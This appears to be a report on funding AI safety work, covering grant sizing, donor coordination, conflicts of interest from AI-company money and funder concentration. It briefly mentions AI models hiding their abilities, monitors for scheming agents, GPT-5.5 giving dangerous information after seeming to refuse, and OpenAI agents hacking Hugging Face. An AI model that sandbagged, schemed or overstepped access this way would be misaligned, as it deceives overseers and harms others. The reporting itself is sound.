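After deciding that a project is worth funding, a grantmaker has to decide how much to give it. Applicants usually request a specific amount, but the grantmaker also needs to know what each part of the money would pay for and who else is likely to contribute.

### One budget, four figures

Suppose the nonprofit that tests whether AI models hide their abilities now has five employees and plans to spend $1.4 million next year.

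| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Five staff at $160,000 each, including taxes and benefits | $800,000 |
| Computing | $200,000 |
| Overhead, such as office and accounting, at 15% of staff and computing | $150,000 |
| Addition to reserves | $250,000 |
| Total | $1,400,000 |

Other donors have promised $600,000, so the budget gap is $800,000. The nonprofit also wants to hire two researchers at $230,000 each, including computing and overhead, so it requests $1.26 million.

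The grantmaker has a bar of 2 units of good per $1,000 and estimates what each use of the money would achieve.

| Use | Cost | Units per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Current team, with computing and overhead | $1,150,000 | 5 |
| One new researcher | $230,000 | 3 |
| Reserves | $250,000 | 2.5 |
| Another new researcher | $230,000 | 1.5 |

With $1.63 million, the nonprofit can pay for everything except the last researcher, and any further dollar falls below the bar. Other donors have promised $600,000, so the nonprofit could still spend $1.03 million at or above the bar. This amount is its room for more funding. On these estimates, the grantmaker should offer more than the budget gap but less than the nonprofit requested.

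Another funder could reach a different figure from the same budget. A funder with a bar of 1 would cover the whole $1.26 million, while one with a bar of 2.7 would exclude the reserves and cover $780,000. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* describes a real disagreement like this from 2014. GiveWell thought the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity, should raise at most $6.3 million, while a donor who relied on GiveWell's analysis preferred $8.3 million.

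The 15% for overhead is also a common limit. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* caps overhead at 10% of direct costs for universities, without exceptions, and typically at 15% for other organisations. If a fiscal sponsor's fee counts as overhead, a fee of 8% of a project's income uses more than half of the 15%.

Some applicants divide their budget into tiers, which lets funders judge the additional spending separately. AI Safety Camp, a remote programme for people new to the field, published a tiered budget on Manifund. The first $126,000 would cover the basic costs of its next edition, and another $54,000 would let it plan further ahead and look for an extra organiser.

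### Published ranges

Many funders set a range before they see an application. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* offers up to $20,000, double the limit in BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. The 1,359 grants listed in *Rapid Grants* average about $3,200, so the maximum isn't typical. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 19 of the newer Seed Grants, which total $1.5 million, or about $79,000 each.

The ranges below come from Manifund and the funders' own pages. The Foresight, Schmidt and governance calls have closed.

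| Programme | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | Varies |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 6 to 12 months |
| Foresight Institute's AI call | Usually $30,000 to $100,000 | Not stated |
| Schmidt Sciences' joint call on multi-agent safety | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 2 years |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Usually $200,000 to $2 million a year | 1 to 2 years |
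| Project Tailwind, seed stage | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months |
| Project Tailwind, scale stage | $20 million to more than $200 million | Not stated |

Our nonprofit's $1.03 million request would fall well within the governance range if its work counted as governance. It would be slightly too large for the Schmidt call, but a funder with a fixed ceiling would probably offer a smaller grant rather than refuse the request.

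### Length, pay and reserves

A two-year grant can cost more than twice as much as a one-year grant. In the second year, the nonprofit would need $1.38 million for its team and the new researcher. It would already have its reserves, but the $600,000 from other donors covers only the first year. A grantmaker who wanted to guarantee both years would therefore have to promise $2.41 million.

A longer grant makes it easier to recruit someone who would have to leave a secure job, but it also commits the funder before anyone knows how the first year went. Coefficient Giving seldom seems to make grants longer than three years. Its grants to BlueDot and Epoch AI cover three years each, and in a call for new charitable funds, outside AI safety, it said it didn't expect to make grants longer than 36 months.

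A funder that promises too much money loses less if the grant is restricted, because the recipient has to return what it doesn't spend or ask for more time. The money still goes unused in the meantime.

Salaries can change the size of a grant more than anything else in the budget. Survival and Flourishing Corp has advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000, according to Manifund. If our nonprofit paid everyone $300,000, its current team would cost almost $2 million a year instead of $1.15 million and produce about 2.9 units per $1,000 instead of 5. The new researcher would produce less than 1.8 units per $1,000 and fall below the bar. But if the higher salary attracted someone who achieved 13% more, that person would clear the bar. A grantmaker should therefore ask whom the nonprofit could hire at each salary, as well as what similar jobs pay. Coefficient Giving tells applicants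 to Project Tailwind to budget for salaries that can compete for top talent.

The nonprofit's $250,000 reserve would cover about two and a half months of its current running costs. This is enough to get through a late payment, but probably not enough to replace a major funder. If grantmakers subtract a nonprofit's savings from its next grant, they give less to a careful organisation than to one that spent everything, but if they ignore savings, they may fund a group that could easily have paid for the work itself.

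Paying by milestone lets a funder promise a large sum without paying it all upfront. The grantmaker could pay $800,000 now and the other $230,000 when the researcher accepts the job. A signed contract is a good milestone because it's easy to check, and the nonprofit can make the offer knowing the money will follow. Research results make worse milestones, since a team that has to produce a particular result by June has a reason to choose safe, predictable questions. BlueDot pays Rapid Grants in one lump sum, but teams it backs at its five-day Incubator Week can get up to $200,000 within two weeks of making good progress.

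An exit grant gives an organisation time to find other money or close properly after a funder decides to leave. The funder may have already concluded that the work falls below its bar, so an exit grant will often fail the test applied to other grants. Most of the benefit comes through other grantees, who can hire with more confidence if they expect fair warning. A cut that is small for the funder can remove most of a grantee's income. When Good Ventures dropped several causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the unwelcome surprise.

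### Limits on one funder's share

A funder can also cap the share of a grantee's budget it pays for. If our grantmaker pays at most half of the nonprofit's $1.63 million, the grant is $815,000. That closes the budget gap but doesn't pay for the new researcher, so the nonprofit has to find another $215,000 elsewhere.

In *GiveWell*, a critical series about the charity evaluator, Hoffman accepts dependence on a single donor as a legitimate reason to make a smaller grant. But a smaller grant reduces that dependence only if another funder contributes. Otherwise, the nonprofit is just as dependent and also short of money.

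American law gives charities a separate reason to want several donors. A public charity generally has to show that at least a third of its support comes from the public, or it may become a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. Grants from Coefficient's donor-advised funds count as public support, but grants from the Good Ventures Foundation don't. The test is a poor measure of how much a charity depends on a few donors, since a charity could apparently pass it even if all its money originally came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

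### Two funders and one gap

In GiveWell's "giver's dilemma", two donors would each fill a charity's whole funding gap if the other didn't. A donor who learns that the other plans to give has a reason to give nothing, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

Suppose two donors have $200,000 each, and a project needs $200,000. Each donor gets 10 points if the project goes ahead, whoever pays for it, and 6 points for spending their own $200,000 on their next favourite project. Neither values the other's next favourite. If both pay for the first project, they split the cost. Each then has $100,000 left for their next favourite, and spending it there is worth 3 points.

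| | Bob pays | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | Alice 13, Bob 13 | Alice 10, Bob 16 |
| Alice waits | Alice 16, Bob 10 | Alice 6, Bob 6 |

Alice should pay if she knows that Bob will wait, because 10 is better than 6, and she should wait if she knows he will pay. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. The project gets its money if either donor visibly commits first, but that donor pays for everything.

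If neither donor can see what the other is doing, the only stable strategy that treats them alike is for each to pay with probability 4/7. Paying and waiting are then both worth 11.7 points on average, so neither donor gains by changing. The chance that both wait is (3/7)², or about 18%, and the project then gets nothing even though each donor thought it was worth the full price. If they agreed to split the cost, each would be certain to get 13 points.

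Real donors may behave better than this. *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (Karnofsky, 2016) discusses models in which people enjoy the act of giving, which economists call a warm glow. Such donors have less reason to wait. A commenter on GiveWell's post pointed out that the conflict largely disappears if Alice and Bob have similar values and trust each other's judgment. If Alice thinks Bob's next favourite is as good as hers, she doesn't mind which of them pays.

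According to an anonymous grantee, they were still discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy in late 2022 or early 2023 when a $200,000 Speculation Grant arrived from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy, which had not yet promised a grant, then agreed to fund the cheaper version of the project's budget, minus the $200,000. An earlier, second-hand public account said that Open Philanthropy had promised a grant and then cut it by exactly the amount the fund later promised, but the person who reported this soon corrected it.

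On one reading, Open Philanthropy filled only the remaining funding gap. Neel Nanda, a Manifund regrantor, said Open Philanthropy had once reduced a grant to him in the same way, which he considered extremely reasonable because the grant was for a fixed period of research. He added that extra money can harm a project by making it grow too fast.

The grantee found it unfair that the fund's $200,000 had, in effect, paid for Open Philanthropy's other priorities. The project got no more than Open Philanthropy alone might have given it, and the fund had no say in how Open Philanthropy used the money it saved. The grantee also regretted not making it clear that part of the fund's money wasn't restricted to the same programme. If that part could have paid for something else, Open Philanthropy subtracted too much from its own grant.

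Both readings fit the facts, and which is right depends on whether the project could have used another $200,000 well. If it couldn't, Open Philanthropy was right not to overpay. If it could, the deduction gave the Survival and Flourishing Fund a reason to avoid any project that Open Philanthropy might support, which would be bad for applicants.

### Sharing plans, splitting costs and matching

Funders waste less effort if they tell each other what they plan to pay for. *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposes a public database, because every funder currently has to work out for itself who needs money. But sharing this information doesn't remove the temptation to let another funder pay, and honest donors can lose out.

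The SCI donor had told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own $6.3 million limit, the donor would have added nothing to SCI's total. If the donor had given last without telling GiveWell, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these totals, at $6.8 million, so the gift added half as much as it would have if the donor had not disclosed it. The donor agreed to this, but a less public-spirited donor might not disclose a planned gift.

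GiveWell also had Good Ventures announce its grants before the main giving season. This let smaller donors give without worrying that Good Ventures would respond by giving less. Good Ventures gave up the advantage of deciding last, which is easier for a large funder than for a small one.

A fixed share avoids some of the bargaining. GiveWell once recommended that Good Ventures cover half of its top charities' funding gaps, reasoning that other donors might withdraw if it paid for everything. Hoffman replied that this makes sense only on very pessimistic assumptions about donors' willingness to cooperate, which nobody had seriously tested. He also thought Good Ventures should pay much more than half, given its size. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* similarly questions why a large donor should guard against freeloading before any has occurred. In the AI safety case above, the larger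 funder was the one that reduced its grant.

As an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Habryka used a different rule for sharing costs, in which each funder pays half of what it thinks the project should get in total. If one would give $100,000 and the other $150,000, the project gets $125,000. Funders on *Lightcone Commons*, who split costs in proportion to their budgets, would give it the full $150,000, with the more enthusiastic funder paying the extra $50,000 alone. This seems fairer, but the budgets include only what each funder brings to the round. At the amounts planned at launch, Tallinn would have paid twice as much as Moskovitz for any project they both wanted, although Moskovitz gives away far more overall.

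When funders pool their money, none of them can leave the others to pay for a project the pool supports, but each has less control over what the money supports. The Alignment Project at UK AISI, for example, is a pooled fund that started with more than £15 million in July 2025 and has since announced its first 60 grants.

Matching makes one donor's payment depend on another's. Suppose Alice says she will pay $100,000 only if Bob does the same. If Bob believes her, he gets 13 points by agreeing and 6 by refusing. But if he refuses, Alice would rather pay for everything than let the project fail, so the offer works only if she is really willing to give up a project she likes. Tallinn made a similar offer to give Lightcone Commons $10 million only if other funders put in as much.

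The same condition decides whether a match is counterfactual, meaning that it moves money that would otherwise have done less good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations to AI Safety Camp one to one until 31 March 2026, with $50,000 of the match remaining at the time of the appeal. Suppose a donor gave $1,000, and there was a 40% chance that other donors would have claimed the whole match anyway. The gift then brings in $600 of matching money on average. If the fund would otherwise have spent that $600 on something 80% as good, the match adds $120 of value, so the gift does as much good as $1,120 rather than $2,000.

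### Larger grants now, or later?

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025 and over twice as much as in 2024. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. Its case for growing now is partly that AI may advance quickly and partly that organisations need time to grow before new donors arrive.

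Suppose a group of 10 people can at most double in size each year, and new donors will appear in two years. If early grants let it start growing now, it can have 40 people when the donors arrive. If it waits, it will still have 10 and will need another two years to reach 40. But if it grows now and the new donors never come, it will have to lose the 30 people it added, or somebody will have to provide another $6.9 million a year to keep them, at $230,000 a person.

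The evidence for each half of this argument is mixed. Zvi expects many new donors when Anthropic and OpenAI go public, but Coefficient admits that nobody knows how much money will come or when. Some organisations grow much faster than the example assumes. BlueDot went from 6 people to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year. A group that can triple in six months could wait until the donors appear. Research teams may need longer because they have to find people who can supervise the newcomers. Timaeus, for example, took about three years from its first regrants to its merger into Resolution.

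The clearest risk of growing quickly is that the work gets worse. Nanda said he knew of several AI safety projects that had tried to scale too fast, though he didn't name them. Zvi, by contrast, found much better opportunities in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round than in earlier ones, and would gladly have given his choices far more money than the round had. Coefficient says it still rejects many good proposals and doesn't think every organisation should grow. These are the opinions of people close to the grants, and the largest grants are still too recent to show whether those opinions are right.

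Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In May, it said its own hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer new grantmakers than planned. If people are scarcer than money, organisations may spend part of their larger grants outbidding each other for the same researchers, which would inflate salaries. Higher pay helps the field only if it attracts people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, particularly at AI companies, or keeps people who would have left. Job advertisements show that some salaries are high, but they don't show how much grants have raised them or where the new employees came from.

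Dependence on one funder is easier to estimate. If our nonprofit accepts the $1.03 million, hires the researcher and then loses that funder after a year, its costs would exceed its remaining income by $65,000 a month, and its reserves would last less than four months. FAR.AI is safer because it has several large funders. A group that can't find more than one could ask for a longer grant, larger reserves or the promise of a final year's funding. Each would make growing quickly less risky, but would leave the funder with less money for other groups.

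## Money linked to AI companies

A nonprofit that doesn't want to depend on Coefficient Giving may find that the next large funder got its money from an AI company. This is a problem if the nonprofit tests that company's models or campaigns for laws that would bind the company. How serious the problem is depends on who controls the money and what they stand to gain.

| Link to the company | Example | Influence it allows | How someone might detect it |
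|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives its own money | OpenAI's grants to think tanks | Choosing the questions, setting conditions, dropping critics | Reading contracts, looking for delayed publication |
| A foundation owns shares in the company | OpenAI Foundation | Avoiding work that could lower the share price | Comparing its grants with those of unconnected funders |
| A donor got rich from the company's shares | Anthropic's founders and staff | The same, and recipients may try to please future donors | Comparing recipients' positions before and after a gift, if the gift is public |
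| A grantmaker has friends or family at the company | Holden Karnofsky in 2017 | Trusting friends too easily, hesitating to fund their critics | Checking disclosures, asking someone without ties to judge the same grant |

Funders rarely need to tell a think tank what to write, because one that hopes for another grant may soften its wording or choose a safer subject without being asked, and outsiders never see what it left out.

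### Gifts from the companies themselves

In August 2026 OpenAI awarded grants to 14 outside projects on the economic and social effects of AI. The recipients include the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Tax Foundation, and think tanks as far apart politically as the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the grants as a way for others to test, challenge and build on proposals it published in April. A recipient that rejects all of those proposals can still spend a year on questions OpenAI chose. A group that wants to study whether to halt the development of more powerful models would probably need other funding.

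Some companies give computing power or services instead of cash. Manifund reports that in October Nvidia committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data, has promised $5 million for safety research, partly as time with its experts. Mercor's published rules exclude start-ups that sell training data, a condition that probably does little harm.

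Unpublished funding conditions are more worrying. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test for AI models, with money from OpenAI. Their agreement prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying, and Epoch later admitted that it should have pushed for more openness. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But the agreement limited what Epoch told people about its research, which makes this one of the clearest known cases of company money changing a safety group's behaviour.

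Companies also pay outside groups to evaluate their models. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs when the biosecurity nonprofit assessed GPT-5.5 in 2026. This is a fee rather than a gift, but an evaluator who wants another contract has the same reason as a gift recipient to judge the company favorably.

### Pools that companies pay into

Pooling money from several donors can reduce a company's influence over any one grant. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund opened in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt.

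Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects such as Apollo Research's monitors for catching AI agents that scheme, and a Morgan State University study of how people perform cybersecurity work with and without AI. The forum's *Latest from the FMF* also describes the fund's support for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. SecureBio now finds in its own evaluations that leading models outscore every human expert it has tested in their own field. The AI companies' money evidently didn't stop the fund from supporting research that could embarrass them.

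Any influence from the companies is more likely to show in the fund's choice of subjects. The projects it supports build tests, monitors and defences, which the companies can use themselves. An industry body was unlikely to pay for a campaign to make such tests compulsory. The fund now seems to be winding down. By 1 November 2026 it had announced no grantees that year, and it plans to spend its remaining money on narrow research projects.

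Companies are further removed from grant decisions in the Alignment Project, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs it. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as well as Schmidt Sciences, JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds new safety organisations. A company that dislikes a grant can refuse to contribute again, but it can't easily take back its share of that grant. The institute still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it relies on them for early access to their models.

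### The OpenAI Foundation's shares

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns roughly a quarter of it. At the end of 2025, the foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or about one dollar for every $4,000 it held.

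If stricter rules for AI companies lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, roughly 40 times what it gave away in 2025. Its staff may never do this calculation when considering a grant to a group that wants such rules, and they may fund the group anyway. But the Foundation and the company have nearly the same board members, who would find it hard to forget about the shares.

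Because the Foundation controls OpenAI, it could also make the company delay a model or spend more on safety, which no other funder can do. Such decisions might do more good than any of its grants, so judging the Foundation only by its grants could leave out the most important things it does.

The Foundation's shares are also hard to turn into grants. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that investors valued OpenAI about 47% higher in November 2026 than in March. But the company has delayed its stock market listing, so the Foundation can't simply sell shares to the public.

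### The missing list of AI resilience grants

The Foundation's work on AI safety is part of its AI resilience programme, run by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Zaremba says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants in June 2026 and would announce them soon. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the $130 million is for AI safety in the narrow sense.

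By 1 November the Foundation still hadn't published a list of these grants, though it has named recipients in other programmes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) names several of the projects sharing more than $125 million for scientific data, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists all 163 nonprofits that are to share $50 million. Some AI resilience grants may involve security work that is better kept confidential, but probably not all of them do. Until the list appears, outsiders can't check whether the Foundation funds groups that criticise OpenAI.

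The Foundation's larger promises are even further from being paid. It has committed $25 billion to AI resilience and health research, but The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* noted that it had not said how quickly it would give the money. It also plans to invest at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes. *Inside Philanthropy* pointed out that this goal counts approved agreements, not cash. By that measure, the Foundation was three-quarters of the way to its goal in late September 2026, although most of the money was still unpaid.

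### SecureBio's grant and its report on GPT-5.5

One recipient, SecureBio, announced in August that the Foundation had granted it $17.2 million, probably as part of the $130 million. The money will help its Detection team find new pathogens, including engineered ones, in wastewater and nasal swabs. The team aims to get usable results three days after collecting a sample, down from fourteen.

SecureBio's AI team evaluates OpenAI's models, so the organisation set limits before accepting the grant. It can spend the grant only on Detection, whose leadership and budgets are separate from the AI team's. The grant places no restrictions on what anyone at SecureBio can research, publish or say.

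These limits were tested in April, when SecureBio had been discussing the grant for months without getting an answer and had strong reason to keep OpenAI happy. Its AI team still published an assessment of GPT-5.5 that included serious criticism. On several tests, the model seemed to refuse a dangerous question but then gave a closely related answer that supplied the same information.

This is encouraging, but it is only one report, and SecureBio's leaders knew that people would look for bias. Influence would more likely show up as reports gradually becoming more generous over several years, especially if Detection depended on a second grant. SecureBio has also received money from Anthropic employees while evaluating Anthropic's models, so it can't avoid the problem by using one company to offset the other's influence.

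OpenAI could benefit from the grant even if the money doesn't change anything SecureBio says. OpenAI can cite the grant as proof that someone is dealing with biological risks, which may reduce the pressure on the company to make its models safer. A contract can't prevent this, but critics can reject the excuse.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to a January 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which NDTV covered in *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. Fortune (2026) reported that other employees had committed shares that could be worth billions, and that the company said it would match them.

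Much less is known about completed gifts. Under an early version of the matching scheme, new employees could reportedly pledge up to half of their shares, and Anthropic would add three shares for each one pledged. Some of these shares seem to have gone into donor-advised funds already. If so, the employees can't take them back, but AI safety charities may not have received any of the money yet. The founders' pledge to give 80% is public but presumably not legally binding.

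Forecasts of what Anthropic's founders will give depend mostly on the company's share price. Fortune cited a Forbes estimate that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which didn't reflect talks that valued the company above its earlier $183 billion. The figures below assume that the founders' percentage of the company stays the same, so they are too high for the later valuations if Anthropic has issued many new shares.

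| Value of Anthropic | 80% of the founders' wealth |
|---|---|
| $183 billion | $21 billion |
| $350 billion | $40 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $136 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $170 billion |

Anthropic had not yet listed on the stock market in early November 2026. Potential investors were discussing a value of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, down from the $1.5 trillion they had expected earlier, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026). At the lower end, this change alone cuts the forecast by $34 billion, about 18 times what Manifund's main funders expected to give in 2026, even though actual donations had not changed.

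A listing would make the shares much easier to sell, although staff usually have to wait several months before selling. It could also create many new donors at once. Fortune (2026) reported in August that roughly 400 current and former SpaceX employees had stakes worth more than $100 million each after the company listed. Some of Anthropic's new millionaires will care about AI safety, since that is partly why they joined, but the founders' pledge isn't tied to any particular cause.

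This money could influence nonprofits before they receive it. A nonprofit that expects hundreds of rich Anthropic employees to start giving next year may hesitate to call for a law that Anthropic opposes. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because no one has donated yet. They may not be able to trace later gifts either, since a donor-advised fund can pay a charity without revealing the donor's name.

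### Funders who invested in Anthropic

Tallinn, who backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, who backs Coefficient; Eric Schmidt, who backs Schmidt Sciences; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic.

The 2021 announcement doesn't show which investors still hold their shares. Moskovitz reportedly moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. He can't spend the profits on himself, but he still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

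Tallinn's grants are some evidence that an investor can keep an independent view. His stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could reduce the value of an AI company. He also funded most of the grants the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in the years when it supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. Applicants who don't know Tallinn's views well may still be careful about criticising Anthropic.

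Owning shares in an AI company can also give a funder a reason to be hard on that company's competitors. Coefficient is paying for a large expansion of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Much of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz, who invested in OpenAI's main rival. Nothing suggests that this affected the investigation, but OpenAI could use the connection to dismiss a report it didn't like.

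### Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy publicly explained that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money itself. Under the partnership, Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help shape its approach to safety and governance.

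Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Dario and Daniela Amodei later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who had by then married Daniela, gave up his OpenAI board seat in 2021 and joined Anthropic in 2025.

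Critics of the grant say it helped OpenAI, which went on to speed up the race to build more powerful AI. The grant may also have reassured researchers who cared about safety that OpenAI was a good place to work. Defenders can answer that OpenAI's other backers had already pledged $1 billion, so it would probably have grown just as fast without Open Philanthropy. On this view, $30 million was a reasonable price for a vote on the board of what might become one of the world's most important companies.

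The defence is fairly convincing about the money but weaker about the board seat. Karnofsky held the seat for four years, and outsiders know little about what he achieved with it. In November 2023 the board, which included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and she lost her seat. Once staff and investors had a lot of money at stake, influence over the board gave much less control than it had seemed to. Open Philanthropy couldn't have known this in 2017, but it could have expected that a company raising far more money from other people would also listen to them.

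Readers could learn about the relationships from the disclosure, but not whether someone without them would have made the same grant. Open Philanthropy could have asked an outsider to write a recommendation before it decided. Full recusal would have been awkward because the plan depended on Karnofsky working closely with OpenAI, and his friendships there probably made the partnership easier to arrange.

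### What the safeguards miss

Coefficient expects to invest in several for-profit AI and biosecurity companies over the next few years. Under a policy it announced on 22 October 2026, Coefficient and Good Ventures will by default donate all the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The policy aims to keep Coefficient's grants for AI policy independent of companies that AI policy would affect. According to the foundation, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

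This safeguard is strong but incomplete. Coefficient already funds the Against Malaria Foundation. If the donated shares rise in value by $50 million, Coefficient could give the charity up to $50 million less of its own money and spend the savings elsewhere, so it may still benefit a little when the companies do well. The policy also allows exceptions, since it applies only "by default", and it doesn't cover shares that Moskovitz bought separately. A grantmaker who recommended an investment may also still want that company to succeed.

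Astralis avoids more of these problems by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. Its grantees can criticise Anthropic without worrying that Anthropic's staff will stop funding Astralis. But the rule as stated doesn't cover outside investors, who may own far more shares than an ordinary employee. It also puts Astralis at a disadvantage that will grow if Anthropic's staff start giving billions, because other funders can accept that money and might come to shape the field far more than Astralis does.

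Recusal works best when one person has a conflict and their colleagues don't. An evaluator who owns shares in Anthropic can leave the room, but their colleagues may still know their opinion, and some of those colleagues may be friends with the applicant. Recusal doesn't help when the conflicted person is the funder. Tallinn, for example, can't recuse himself from deciding how to spend his own money.

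Every funder could easily disclose more, but disclosure relies on someone else to act on the information. Limits that a recipient sets for itself are more useful when they constrain what it does in practice, as SecureBio's separate budgets do. Even so, SecureBio's leaders care about the whole organisation, and losing a $17.2 million grant would hurt it whichever team had spent the money.

None of these rules covers what a grantee owns. Coefficient Giving thinks many people working at leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it wants to fund them. Such a founder might leave Anthropic with several million dollars in shares and set up a group that rates AI companies on safety. Coefficient could fund the group while owning no Anthropic shares itself, but the founder would still get richer if Anthropic got a good rating. A funder could fix this fairly easily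 by asking founders to sell or donate their shares, or at least to publish what they hold.

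## How the money is spread across funders and fields

In 2025, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money that Manifund counted, which made it hard for a nonprofit to replace one funder with another. Conflicts of interest matter more when funders are hard to replace.

### Thirteen funders compared

The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin, and "(e)" marks an estimate or projection by Manifund.

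| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Staff statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (e) | No list of grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit, all subjects |
| Astralis | Not given | $100M | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Main round only |
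| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Platform's forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (e) | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (e) | No totals published |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M (e) | Grants so far, projected to December |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Jan Beckers) | Not given | $10M (e) | €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M (e) | Donations so far, projected to December |
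| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | $1.2M | $4M (e) | Mostly the old fund's remaining money |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

Coefficient's share of the funding falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. A common measure of concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares, which equals the number of funders when they all give the same amount. It rises from 1.8 in 2025 to 3.0 in 2026, so the funding is becoming less concentrated, but it is still as concentrated as if it came from three equal funders.

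Much of that improvement depends on the OpenAI Foundation. Without its $250 million, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62% and the score would be 2.4. Longview's figure is also uncertain. In July, Manifund estimated $354 million by doubling the growth in Longview's published total over the first half of the year. The November edition uses $200 million instead, from a hiring page that Longview has taken down.

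By 1 November, funders had published or announced grants totaling only about $600 million, roughly a third of the expected $1.85 billion. Some of the rest was probably still to come in November and December, and some had gone to undisclosed recipients.

The table also leaves out some funders. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, more than Manifund did. General foundations are easy to miss because they may file AI safety under another heading. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for meetings where leading scientists from different countries discuss AI risks. The foundation files the 2026 part under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Adding such grants barely changes Coefficient's share.

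Counting promised money can overstate funding. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund thinks the money never materialised, and the fund's website no longer mentions the pledge.

### Whose money is it?

Some of the money appears in two rows. Coefficient funds BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Removing all of BlueDot's row and the other overlaps lowers the 2026 total by only about $16 million, or less than 1%.

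Grouping the money by original donor makes more difference. Dustin Moskovitz, who provided most of Coefficient's money, also provided $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. The table below assumes that Coefficient's $1 billion doesn't include these two amounts.

| Assumption | Share of 2026 money from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
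|---|---|
| All of Coefficient's money is theirs, and nothing else | 54% |
| Add his other gifts and remove the overlaps | 56% |
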